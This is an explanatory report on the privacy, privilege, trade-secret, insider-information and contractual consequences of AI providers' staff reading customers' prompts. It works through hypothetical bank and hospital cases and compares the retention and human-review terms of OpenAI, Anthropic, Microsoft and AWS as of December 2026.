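The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applies the ruling to the GDPR. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, whether data is personal for an independent recipient depends on what that recipient could find out itself, while for a processor it depends on what its controller knows or could find out. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency because the retailer knows who the customers are.

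A reviewer might see a masked transcript that says "Person 1, a nurse at Hospital A, has been posting about her divorce". If the provider is the customer's processor, the transcript is personal data however good the masking is, because the customer has the original thread. If the provider is a controller, the test is whether the provider itself can identify the nurse, and it has usually stored the original too. The same test applies to its reviewer, who works for the provider and is not an independent recipient. It would also apply to an outside moderation company acting on the provider's instructions, because that company would be the provider's processor.

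An independent organisation would be an exception if it received only the masked text, used it for its own purposes and could not identify anyone. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that receives excerpts from patient records and decides for itself what to do with them. A customer could create a similar situation by masking the text before the provider received it, as long as the provider was a controller for the review. Even then, the customer would have to tell people who receives their data, because the third finding depends on what the customer knew.

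Free text is also difficult to make anonymous. An EDPB draft proposes three tests: whether someone could isolate one person's records, link them to other data or infer something about the person. If a long thread replaces a nurse's name with "Person 1", a reviewer could still follow everything about her, and a web search for nurses who posted about a divorce that month might produce her name. Under the draft, a failed test calls for further analysis and does not automatically make the text personal data, but it makes a claim of anonymity hard to defend.

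Masking seldom takes material outside the scope of the GDPR, but it is a worthwhile safeguard because it reduces what the reviewer learns and helps the provider show that the review is proportionate.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus has changed the definition

By early December 2026, the EU had not changed the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the European Commission had proposed a change in the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. Under the text that National Law Review quotes, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. The EDPB and the EDPS object that this goes further than the SRB ruling.

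The member states have also declined to follow the Commission. They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned on November 17.

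Even the Commission's version of the narrower definition would make little difference to a typical review, because a provider that holds the original thread can identify the people in it. The change could help a provider that only ever received masked text.

### Health data in the United States

Coverage under the main US law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), depends more on who holds the data than on how sensitive it is. The law applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and a few related organisations, and to the "business associates" that handle protected health information for them. HIPAA covers a hospital's patient records, but not the sick notes that the hospital or an ordinary bank holds as an employer. The GDPR would treat all of these as health data.

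Before a hospital sends patient information to an AI provider, HIPAA requires the two to sign a business associate agreement (BAA). The agreement sets out what the provider may do with the information and requires it to protect that information and report breaches. It can also let the provider use the information for its own "proper management and administration". A provider can therefore act partly for itself and remain a business associate, though that phrase may not cover every kind of misuse review.

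HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule also requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what a task needs. Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, but misuse review is not treatment. If a flagged conversation contains a full patient history and the question is about one drug dose, the reviewer should not open the whole history by default. The rule resembles data minimisation under the GDPR.

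Signing a BAA does not necessarily stop a provider from storing health data for safety or letting people read it. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows customers to use its most capable models with health data, including the required 30 days of storage, if they choose an eligible product. The settings are easy to get wrong:

| How the customer uses the Claude API | Does the BAA apply? | Are covered models available? |
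|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API, ZDR | Yes | No |
| Regular API, standard retention | No | Yes |

The last row is dangerous because a hospital developer who turns off ZDR to try a newer model would get access to it but lose the BAA's coverage, leaving any patient data in the prompts outside the agreement. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* allows an exception to the second row if Anthropic has expressly authorised an organisation to use covered models with ZDR. Anthropic's BAA does not cover Claude bought through a cloud host, so a hospital using Bedrock would need to ask AWS about coverage.

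OpenAI lets customers with a business associate agreement (BAA) send health information through eligible parts of its API "even if data is retained". This permission includes customers under Safety Retention, where people may review flagged content. A hospital should therefore ask how reviewers apply the minimum-necessary rule, since a BAA alone does not establish this.

### An impact assessment for one email

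In a hypothetical case, an HR officer in the bank's Frankfurt office receives an email from an employee explaining a six-week absence. The employee had accidentally drunk a pesticide that her brother had poured into a water bottle, and she lists the product, the amount and the symptoms her doctor treated. The officer pastes the email into the bank's assistant and asks for a sympathetic reply. A classifier flags the exchange as possible chemical-weapons research, and a second automated check gives the same result. The provider plans to send the exchange to a contractor in Manila for review.

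A real impact assessment would cover the whole review programme, but one awkward email is a good way to test it:

| Question | Answer in this case | Answer that would stop the review |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person need to read it? | Possibly, as both automated checks were wrong | A better check could clear it |
| Who is responsible? | The bank for the reply, and probably the provider for the review | Neither company accepts responsibility |
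| What is the legal basis? | Legitimate interests, because of the danger of chemical weapons | The employee's interests outweigh the safety benefit |
| Which exception covers the health data? | None is obvious | None applies |
| How much will the reviewer see? | The email and the request | The officer's entire history, by default |
| When will the provider delete it? | Soon after clearing the flag | It has set no date |
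| Do people know? | The staff privacy notice mentions the provider and its reviewers | The bank has told staff nothing |
| Is the transfer lawful? | Standard clauses, with a check of Philippine law | The contractor has no safeguards in place |

The provider can go ahead with this review only if it finds a suitable exception in EU or German law for handling the employee's health data. The bank can rely on its duties under employment law to manage her sick leave, but those duties do not require a contractor to check her email for weapons research. She has not given explicit consent, and asking her would be slow and upsetting. Moving the reviewer to Frankfurt would solve the transfer problem, but the provider would still need an exception for the health data.

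The bank could ask another HR officer who already handles sick notes to read the email and tell the provider only that the flag was false. The provider would have to trust the bank's answer, which is reasonable for a single flag about a poisoning but less so if the same account kept triggering the chemical-weapons classifier. Better still, the first officer could have left out the pesticide, the amount and the symptoms, since the assistant could have written a kind reply without them.

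## Legal privilege, trade secrets and regulated information

Unlike the HR officer in Frankfurt, a lawyer who wants a merger memo summarised can't leave out the sensitive details, because they are the substance of the memo. Few of them concern any individual, so the GDPR barely protects them. Other duties protect them under the laws on legal advice, trade secrets, share trading and bank supervision, and under the company's own contracts.

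In a hypothetical case, a US bank secretly plans to buy a listed payments company. The bank's law firm writes a memo on the legal risks. The memo gives the price, describes a security flaw in the payments company's software, includes test code that exploits the flaw, and quotes the bank's confidential rating from its regulator. One of the bank's in-house lawyers pastes the memo into an AI assistant that the bank buys on enterprise terms and asks for a one-page version for the board. The test code triggers a flag, and a second automated check confirms the flag. A reviewer working for the provider then reads the memo, sees that it is legal advice and clears it.

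### Privilege and disclosure to outsiders

Lawyer-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyer from an opponent or the government. In *United States v. Heppner*, the US federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) set out three elements: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, it must be intended to be confidential and actually kept so, and it must be made to get or give legal advice. The merger memo met all three before the in-house lawyer opened the assistant.

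A client who voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider usually waives the privilege. An exception covers people who help the lawyer give the advice. It goes back to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an appeals court compared an accountant at a tax law firm to an interpreter, because a lawyer may need either one to understand the client. An AI assistant that summarises advice for the board could plausibly fit this exception. A human reviewer fits it poorly, because checking whether someone has broken the provider's rules doesn't help anybody give or understand legal advice.

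Companies already trust outside email hosts and copy services with privileged papers, under duties of confidentiality, and courts don't normally treat this as waiving privilege. This is the bank's best argument, but the reviewer has read the memo, whereas an email host's staff seldom open the messages.

US law also protects "work product", which is material prepared in anticipation of litigation. A party normally waives this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. A reviewer bound to secrecy is not an opponent and is unlikely to pass the material to one, so human review threatens work product protection much less than it threatens attorney-client privilege. An ordinary merger memo is not work product, however, because it is not prepared for litigation.

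### Court rulings on AI conversations

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. Judge Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, the exchanges were not confidential, and Heppner was not using Claude to obtain legal advice. He based the confidentiality finding on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, and human review played no part in his reasoning.

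The bank is in a better position than Heppner, because its memo was already privileged and its contract has stronger confidentiality terms. But Rakoff wrote in a footnote that if Heppner had entered advice that was already privileged, he would have waived the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". Rakoff turned to the privacy policy only after saying this. Read literally, his statement about waiver would apply to an enterprise account too. The footnote answers a point that Heppner's lawyer made in passing, so other courts may give it little weight, but the bank's opponents would quote it.

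Rakoff left open one possible exception. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, he wrote, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) suggests that businesses have lawyers oversee any legal use of AI, and warns that the ruling's reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. No court has yet adopted this reading.

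The ruling has critics. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that the ruling would deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, argue that disclosure matters because the recipient might testify, be forced to hand the material over, or choose to reveal it. In their view, Claude poses none of these risks. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that a model trained on a prompt might later reproduce parts of it.

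A ban on training would largely deal with that reply, but human review creates a different problem for McCormack and Klapper's argument. A reviewer can remember the memo, repeat it and testify about it, so the argument is much stronger for a prompt that only software has handled than for one a person has read.

Most of the other American rulings favour the user, but they concern work product. According to the law firm Dechert, a court in the 2025 case *Concord v. Anthropic* had already accepted that prompts and AI settings can be a lawyer's work product. The table compares *Heppner* with five other trial-court rulings issued at nearly the same time or later. It draws on the two opinions, a tracker kept by the law firm Crowell (2026), and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

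| Ruling (2026) | Type of account | Role of human review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February 10 | ChatGPT, plan unclear | The judge mentioned "administrators" in the background | Work product protected |
| *United States v. Heppner*, February 17 | Consumer | None | Neither privilege nor work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 30 | Unnamed tool | One party proposed a ban on it | Work product protected, but not the tool's name |
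| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, June 3 | ChatGPT, plan unclear | None reported | Work product protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June 4 | Commercial tool, plan unclear | None reported | Judge quashed a subpoena for the AI records |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, October 21 | Outside AI platforms, plan unclear | None reported | No blanket protection; the party must justify each document |

The *Warner* judge reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere. He didn't consider what would happen if an administrator read the conversation. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the plaintiff proposed barring confidential documents from any service whose terms allowed training or "internal human-in-the-loop review". Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell found the proposal too limited and vague, and wrote her own contract test. Neither judge decided whether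 a user waives any legal protection when a provider's staff read a conversation.

Spencer Fane predicts that confidentiality will be harder to prove for people who use default settings, which let a provider keep, review or train on prompts, than for enterprise customers. That seems right, but enterprise terms can permit review too. According to Jones Walker, another law firm, neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* addressed the situation that matters most to businesses, in which a client uses an enterprise tool at a lawyer's direction and under confidentiality terms. None of the later rulings in the table settled it either.

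In England, the Upper Tribunal drew a sharper distinction in *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). According to Bates Wells, it said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege, while closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoid these risks. Osborne Clarke describes this as the first direct comment on the question by an English court or tribunal. The tribunal was dealing with lawyers' professional conduct, and its two categories don't fit well with how providers work. ChatGPT doesn't publish users' documents, and a closed tool may still have human reviewers. English law generally lets a client share advice in confidence with a few outsiders and keep the privilege against everyone else. That rule would help the bank more than having its software classed as closed.

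### What bar guidance requires of lawyers

A lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality is wider than privilege. It covers nearly everything a lawyer learns about a client's case, including facts that are not privileged, and a lawyer can breach it even if no opponent sees the material.

The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The D.C. Bar explains that before lawyers enter client information into an AI tool, the opinion requires them to assess whether people outside the firm could gain access to that information. For the merger memo, this means finding out whether the provider's staff or contractors may read flagged prompts. JOLT Digest connects the opinion to earlier guidance that allowed cloud services if lawyers took reasonable steps to protect client secrets. On that reading, lawyers may use a tool even if people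 might review their prompts, but they have to weigh that possibility against the sensitivity of the material.

Several states have added their own AI guidance for lawyers. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* applies existing duties to AI without creating new ones. National Law Review reports that a lawyer who deploys a tool without "basic due diligence" on how it works fails the duty of competence. The Illinois ARDC, which disciplines the state's lawyers, considers it generally prudent to get the client's informed consent for limited uses of some tools. It also accepts that lawyers may be unable to turn off AI features built into ordinary software, and encourages them to look for enterprise safeguards instead.

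Lawyers also have to keep checking their AI vendors' data retention policies. After Anthropic's 30-day rule ended zero data retention (ZDR) on its covered models in June 2026, the lawyer Richard Lutkus (2026) called such a policy change "a compliance event" in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. Following the guidance protects a lawyer from discipline, but it doesn't guarantee that a court will uphold the client's privilege.

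### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

US federal law protects business information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law similarly requires reasonable steps. Neither requires absolute secrecy, and manufacturers routinely show secret designs to suppliers under confidentiality agreements. But an owner who reveals a secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential loses the protection, as the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984.

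A contract that lets the provider review interactions probably doesn't destroy a trade secret, as long as the provider and its reviewers must keep the material confidential. This is an inference from how courts treat other suppliers, since none of the AI rulings above decided the question. An employee who pastes source code into a personal account with weaker terms creates a much bigger risk.

Review could still weaken the owner's case. Suppose a company lets only twelve engineers open a formula but allows an assistant to send it to a provider whose outside contractors may read flagged prompts. A competitor accused of stealing the formula would argue that the company didn't take its own restrictions seriously. A company could guard against this argument by keeping its most valuable secrets out of that assistant. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing,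 2026) reports that Anthropic's 30-day rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. Such a restriction would be good evidence of reasonable measures, though the law doesn't require every company to be that cautious.

Dominguez Braswell's contract test in *Morgan* is a useful benchmark, although it is a court order for one lawsuit and not a rule of trade-secret law. A party may enter confidential material into an AI tool only if the contract prohibits the provider from training on it or disclosing it to third parties, unless disclosure is essential to delivering the service. Any third party that receives the material must accept equally strict duties. The party must also be able to have the material deleted on request, and must keep written proof of all these terms.

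A typical misuse-review programme might not pass the test. It doesn't expressly forbid the provider's own employees from reading a prompt, but an outside moderation company is a third party. The provider would call that company's work essential, but a customer could reply that the assistant had already delivered the answer. A fixed 30-day storage period would also be hard to reconcile with deletion on request.

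### Inside information and bank supervision

The planned purchase is inside information, which American lawyers call material non-public information, because it is not public and investors would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. The reviewer would commit insider trading by buying shares in the payments company because of the memo, but not by merely reading it. Under a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty not to trade on it. A confidentiality agreement therefore provides a clear basis for prosecuting a dishonest reviewer.

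It doesn't replace the bank's usual controls. Banks stop staff who work on a deal from trading in the companies involved, and they often monitor those employees' brokerage accounts. The bank can't apply these controls to a reviewer whose name it doesn't know.

EU law makes the missing name a more formal problem. Companies with shares listed in the EU must keep a list of people who work for them and have access to inside information, including the date and time each person got it. If the bank's own shares traded there and the deal was big enough to move their price, the bank would have to decide whether the reviewer belonged on its list. That probably depends on whether the reviewer is working for the bank or for the provider, which also determines who is responsible under the GDPR. Anthropic logs all human access to retained data, as Lutkus notes, so it should be able to identify a reviewer.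 A bank that might need the name should get a right to it in the contract.

The regulator's rating is harder to deal with because the US Federal Reserve treats confidential supervisory information, such as examination reports and ratings, as its own property. The bank can't waive the restriction on sharing it. Under rules the Federal Reserve revised in 2020, a bank may share this information with a technology supplier that needs it to provide a service, if the supplier agrees in writing to protect it and use it only for the contracted service.

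Summarising the memo is such a service, but reading it to enforce the provider's own usage policy arguably isn't, so the bank could be in breach even if the reviewer never tells anyone. This argument is based on the wording of the rules, not on any ruling about AI. Until a regulator decides the question, the bank would do better to remove the rating from the memo before using the assistant. In this case, removing it would hardly affect the summary.

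ZDR would avoid much of this trouble, but companies in the United States now need some justification for choosing it. In a memo on December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to examine whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its people and AI systems did. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that the memo names ZDR as a choice prosecutors should test for reasonableness, considering the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The memo creates no new legal obligations, but a bank that chooses ZDR should still keep its own records of what its staff asked and what the assistant did, under its own access rules.

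### Promises to clients and business partners

The security flaw is the payments company's secret, which the bank learned under a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements typically let a buyer share material with its own staff and professional advisers. If this one doesn't also allow sharing with AI providers, the bank probably broke it when the in-house lawyer pasted in the memo, before any reviewer became involved.

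Giving an AI agent access to a folder can be enough to breach a court's protective order. In the US case *Airbnb v. Tillman*, the order required a defendant who represented himself to certify safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's confidential documents to an AI tool, including deletion and a bar on access by unauthorised people. He gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing such documents, and argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files were on his own drive. On December 2, 2026, the judge ruled that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the reasonable cost of briefing the sanctions motion.

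Tillman's business-level account had better terms than a consumer account, but they did not protect him. Airbnb did not have to show that anyone at OpenAI had read the files. Tillman admitted that he could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Few customers could certify what a provider's reviewers do either, so a company should be careful about making promises about those reviewers' conduct.

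Suppliers face the same difficulty with many clients at once. Suppose an accounting firm has promised its clients a list of every company that holds their data. If it adopts an AI assistant, it must add the provider, any cloud host that stores the prompts, and any outside company that receives samples for review. If a client's contract allows changes by notice, the firm can send an updated list. If the contract requires the client's consent, or promises that nobody outside the firm will see the data, notice would not prevent a breach. The firm would have to renegotiate or keep that client's data out of the assistant.

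Timing can also cause a breach. Anthropic gives customers 15 days to object to a new sub-processor, which may be too short for an accounting firm that owes its clients 30 days' notice. The firm could ask Anthropic for a longer period or promise its clients less notice.

In the merger case, the bank's agreement with the payments company might also require the bank to report any unauthorised access. Because the reviewer cleared the memo, the provider had no misuse to raise with the bank and may never mention that someone read it. Unless the bank's contract requires the provider to report every human review, including those that clear the flag, the bank could have to notify the payments company of a review it doesn't know about.

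## What AI providers' terms allow their staff to read

Enterprise customers can rarely tell from their contract alone who may read their prompts. The contract and its data-processing addendum set out general duties, but the storage periods and the conditions for human review are often on help pages that the provider can update at any time. Anthropic, for instance, uses a help page to list the models covered by its 30-day storage rule. When it adds a model, the rule takes effect for that model on every platform that offers it.

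Anthropic lets its staff read stored conversations only through a controlled process, "for example" when its automated systems have flagged the content. A flag is therefore only one of the permitted reasons, and a buyer should ask for the full list. Anthropic also gives the storage period for covered models as 30 days on one page and "at least" 30 days on another. A firm that has promised its clients deletion within 30 days needs a written maximum.

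### Whose terms apply

The company that bills the customer isn't always the one whose terms determine who can read a prompt. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor for Claude bought directly, through Microsoft Foundry, or through Claude Platform on AWS, but lists AWS as the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud likewise offers one version managed by Anthropic and one managed by Google.

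Microsoft's promises about who its reviewers are and where they work cover what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's. These promises may no longer apply to a bank in Frankfurt that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude within Foundry.

The table compares the standard terms for business customers as of early December 2026. It draws partly on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and AWS's *Data retention*.

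| Service | What it stores by default | Who may read it | What the customer can turn off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff and contractors | Storage and human review, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses for 30 days, or longer after a flag | A small group of approved Anthropic staff | Storage, with an approved ZDR agreement; special terms apply to covered models |
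| Microsoft Foundry, Azure Direct Models | Prompts and responses selected for human review; no stated period | Microsoft employees, after a flag or as part of a suspicious pattern | Storage and human review, with Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | Storage and human review, if the customer qualifies for ZDR |
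| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Nobody routinely; AWS keeps it for automated checks | Storage, if AWS approves ZDR |
| Google Cloud, Claude covered models | Prompts and responses for 30 days, inside Google Cloud | Depends on whether Google or Anthropic manages the service | Storage, if the customer qualifies for ZDR |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Conversations, for a period the administrator sets | Nobody outside the customer's organisation without its permission | The administrator can shorten storage to 90 days |

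AWS describes its own right to read Fable traffic in two ways. On its abuse detection page, AWS limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but on its data retention page it states that it may review the data "on any request". AWS probably follows the narrower version, but a customer who relies on it should ask AWS to confirm it in the contract.

### OpenAI's six arrangements

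OpenAI offers developers six abuse-monitoring arrangements, which differ widely in what its staff may read. Two use Private Safety Processing (PSP), an automated system that looks for misuse across many interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

| Arrangement | How it starts | What OpenAI stores for abuse monitoring | May people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default logs | Automatically | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | Yes |
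| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Customer asks, OpenAI approves | No prompts or responses | No, except certain images |
| ZDR | Customer asks, OpenAI approves | No prompts or responses | No, except certain images |
| ZDR with PSP | Customer with ZDR sets up its own storage | No prompts or responses; the customer holds them | No, except certain images |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI can impose it | Encrypted content on OpenAI's systems | Only if the law requires it, as with certain images |
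| Safety Retention | OpenAI can impose it | Content that its classifiers flag | Yes |

The table covers only abuse monitoring logs, so Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR look alike in it. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI may still store conversations so that its features work. For example, its Responses API, which developers use to build assistants, stores response data for at least 30 days by default. ZDR turns this storage off. Modified Abuse Monitoring could therefore suit a customer worried mainly about OpenAI's reviewers, but not one that has promised its clients that no copies will be stored.

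OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a given customer, after written notice. It can then move the customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention for those models. Its documentation sets no minimum notice period, so a customer should negotiate one.

OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Once it applies, however, OpenAI may store and have people read anything its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement. If OpenAI imposed it because an intruder seemed to be using the bank's account to plan a cyberattack, its staff could also read a wrongly flagged email about an employee's pesticide poisoning. A customer could ask OpenAI to limit this reading to content related to the risk that justified the retention.

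An administrator can also switch off ZDR for a single project by selecting "None", even if the rest of the organisation has it. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires, so a company that keeps OpenAI's reviewers out may need to train its own.

### Refusing human review at Microsoft and Amazon

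Microsoft's equivalent is also called modified abuse monitoring. Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for it. If Microsoft approves, it doesn't store their prompts for abuse monitoring or have people read them. Software may still check each prompt and response as it passes through.

Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. That could hurt the customer if the software misses an intruder using a stolen login, or if it treats the hospital's IT firm as an attacker and nobody at Microsoft can read the thread and see the mistake. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits.

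The IT firm may have applied for the exemption because it had no right to show Microsoft the hospital's emails, and a run of false alarms would not give it that right. Before relying on modified abuse monitoring, the firm should ask whether it could answer a flag with its own explanation and records instead of the emails.

AWS lets Bedrock customers control human review through a retention setting. Under `none`, AWS stores nothing. Under `default`, it follows the model's own policy and may store data for safety checks. Under `aws_review`, AWS staff may also read the data if the model's developer requires human review. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 normally work only with `aws_review` or an older, more permissive setting. Even under `aws_review`, AWS stores nothing for models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

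A project's setting overrides the account's, so a developer could open one project to human review while the bank's main account remained on `none`. The bank can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy. AWS publishes a sample policy that allows storage but blocks human review. Under that policy, customers without ZDR approval cannot use the Fable models. The account-level setting applies to one AWS region at a time, so a bank that operates in Frankfurt and Virginia has to check both.

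Customers can verify some of these settings. In Foundry, the "ContentLogging" attribute appears with the value "false" once Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. If the attribute is missing, storage is still on. On Bedrock, `none` appears among a Fable model's permitted modes if the account has ZDR for that model. The result of either check would be a useful record for an auditor, particularly if someone repeats the check whenever the company adopts a new model.

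### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. It required every prompt and response on both models to be stored for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic cited Best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage by governments, and campaigns to extort money with stolen data. It called its approach conservative and said it would apply the rule to future models of similar ability.

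The rule required customers to turn storage on to use the new models, but they could keep ZDR for older ones. A company buying directly from Anthropic could turn storage on in a separate workspace and keep ZDR elsewhere. On Foundry, it needed a separate Azure subscription. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told clients that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out, which was accurate only for traffic to the new models. A bank that stayed with an older model kept the terms it had negotiated.

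Forrester, a research and advisory firm, also warned that a software supplier could switch its product to Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. The bank's documents would then go to a model with mandatory storage without the bank's agreement. Forrester advised customers to write obligations on AI, data and safety into their suppliers' contracts. A clause requiring the customer's consent before a supplier moves to a model with longer storage or human review would address this case.

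The change was greater on Bedrock. Data sent to earlier models had stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, customers had to select a mode called `provider_data_share`, which AWS said would let it store their data and share it with the model's developer. AWS said Anthropic required human review and 30 days of storage. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and become a "passthrough". That was a fair criticism of the June terms, since a customer may choose a cloud host to keep its data away from the model's developer.

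By November, AWS had reclassified `provider_data_share` as a legacy setting and said it does not share content with model developers "today". AWS staff now do any review. A customer who used Fable 5 on Bedrock in June should still ask whether any of its data went to Anthropic then.

### Customers' objections and OpenAI's reply

Microsoft reportedly told its employees in June that its lawyers were studying the new storage terms, which in effect restricted internal use of Fable 5. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) recounts the concern that customer data and confidential information would pass through the model. The episode was brief at first, because Anthropic withdrew both models on June 12 after a US export-control order unrelated to data storage. Anthropic later brought Fable 5 back with the storage rule still in place.

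DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The storage rule would have left copies of the foundation's private test questions with Anthropic, and the questions would lose much of their value if they leaked. The article reports that many businesses also declined to use the model.

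In a risk report published in August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike its data-logging rule and that the company could lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted the report the following week, when OpenAI announced that it would not adopt such a rule.

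On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that such a system might catch someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools could detect an intrusion. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument for its own rule. Both companies thought detection needed a history of requests, but they disagreed about whether the provider had to hold that history in a form its staff could read.

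OpenAI's current terms are weaker than its promise sounded. It offers zero data retention (ZDR) only to eligible API customers and can withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models. Still, a bank that needed ZDR in August could get it for OpenAI's leading models but not for Anthropic's.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed the plan at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) system could protect data as well as ZDR does. EFS checks for misuse automatically, and the customer can hold the stored data. Anthropic promised eligible customers ZDR until EFS was ready.

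OpenAI's announcement was probably not the only cause, since Bloomberg had the story a day later. Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. These customers generally accepted the security case for storing data, but many in regulated industries found the models difficult to use on those terms. This was partly because adding another company to those holding their data meant notifying all their own customers and changing contracts.

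Willing described the September announcement as Anthropic backing away from the requirement. That is true of storage by Anthropic, but the plan under EFS still includes keeping a history of prompts and responses, which customers can choose to store in their own cloud accounts. The change weakens Anthropic's original case for holding the data itself, but not the case for monitoring across many requests.

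### The terms in force in early December

The 30-day rule is still the default for all six covered models (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos). Customers who want a different arrangement have two options, both of which require approval from Anthropic or the cloud host.

One is temporary ZDR, which Anthropic offers to eligible customers for the three Fable models, for a limited time and for "their own internal business applications". The IT firm's internal assistant would seem to qualify, even when an engineer uses it on the hospital's emails. A chatbot that the firm builds for the hospital's own staff probably would not, unless Anthropic had agreed terms for that product. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply.

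Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud host's can read the conversations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Foundry to follow.

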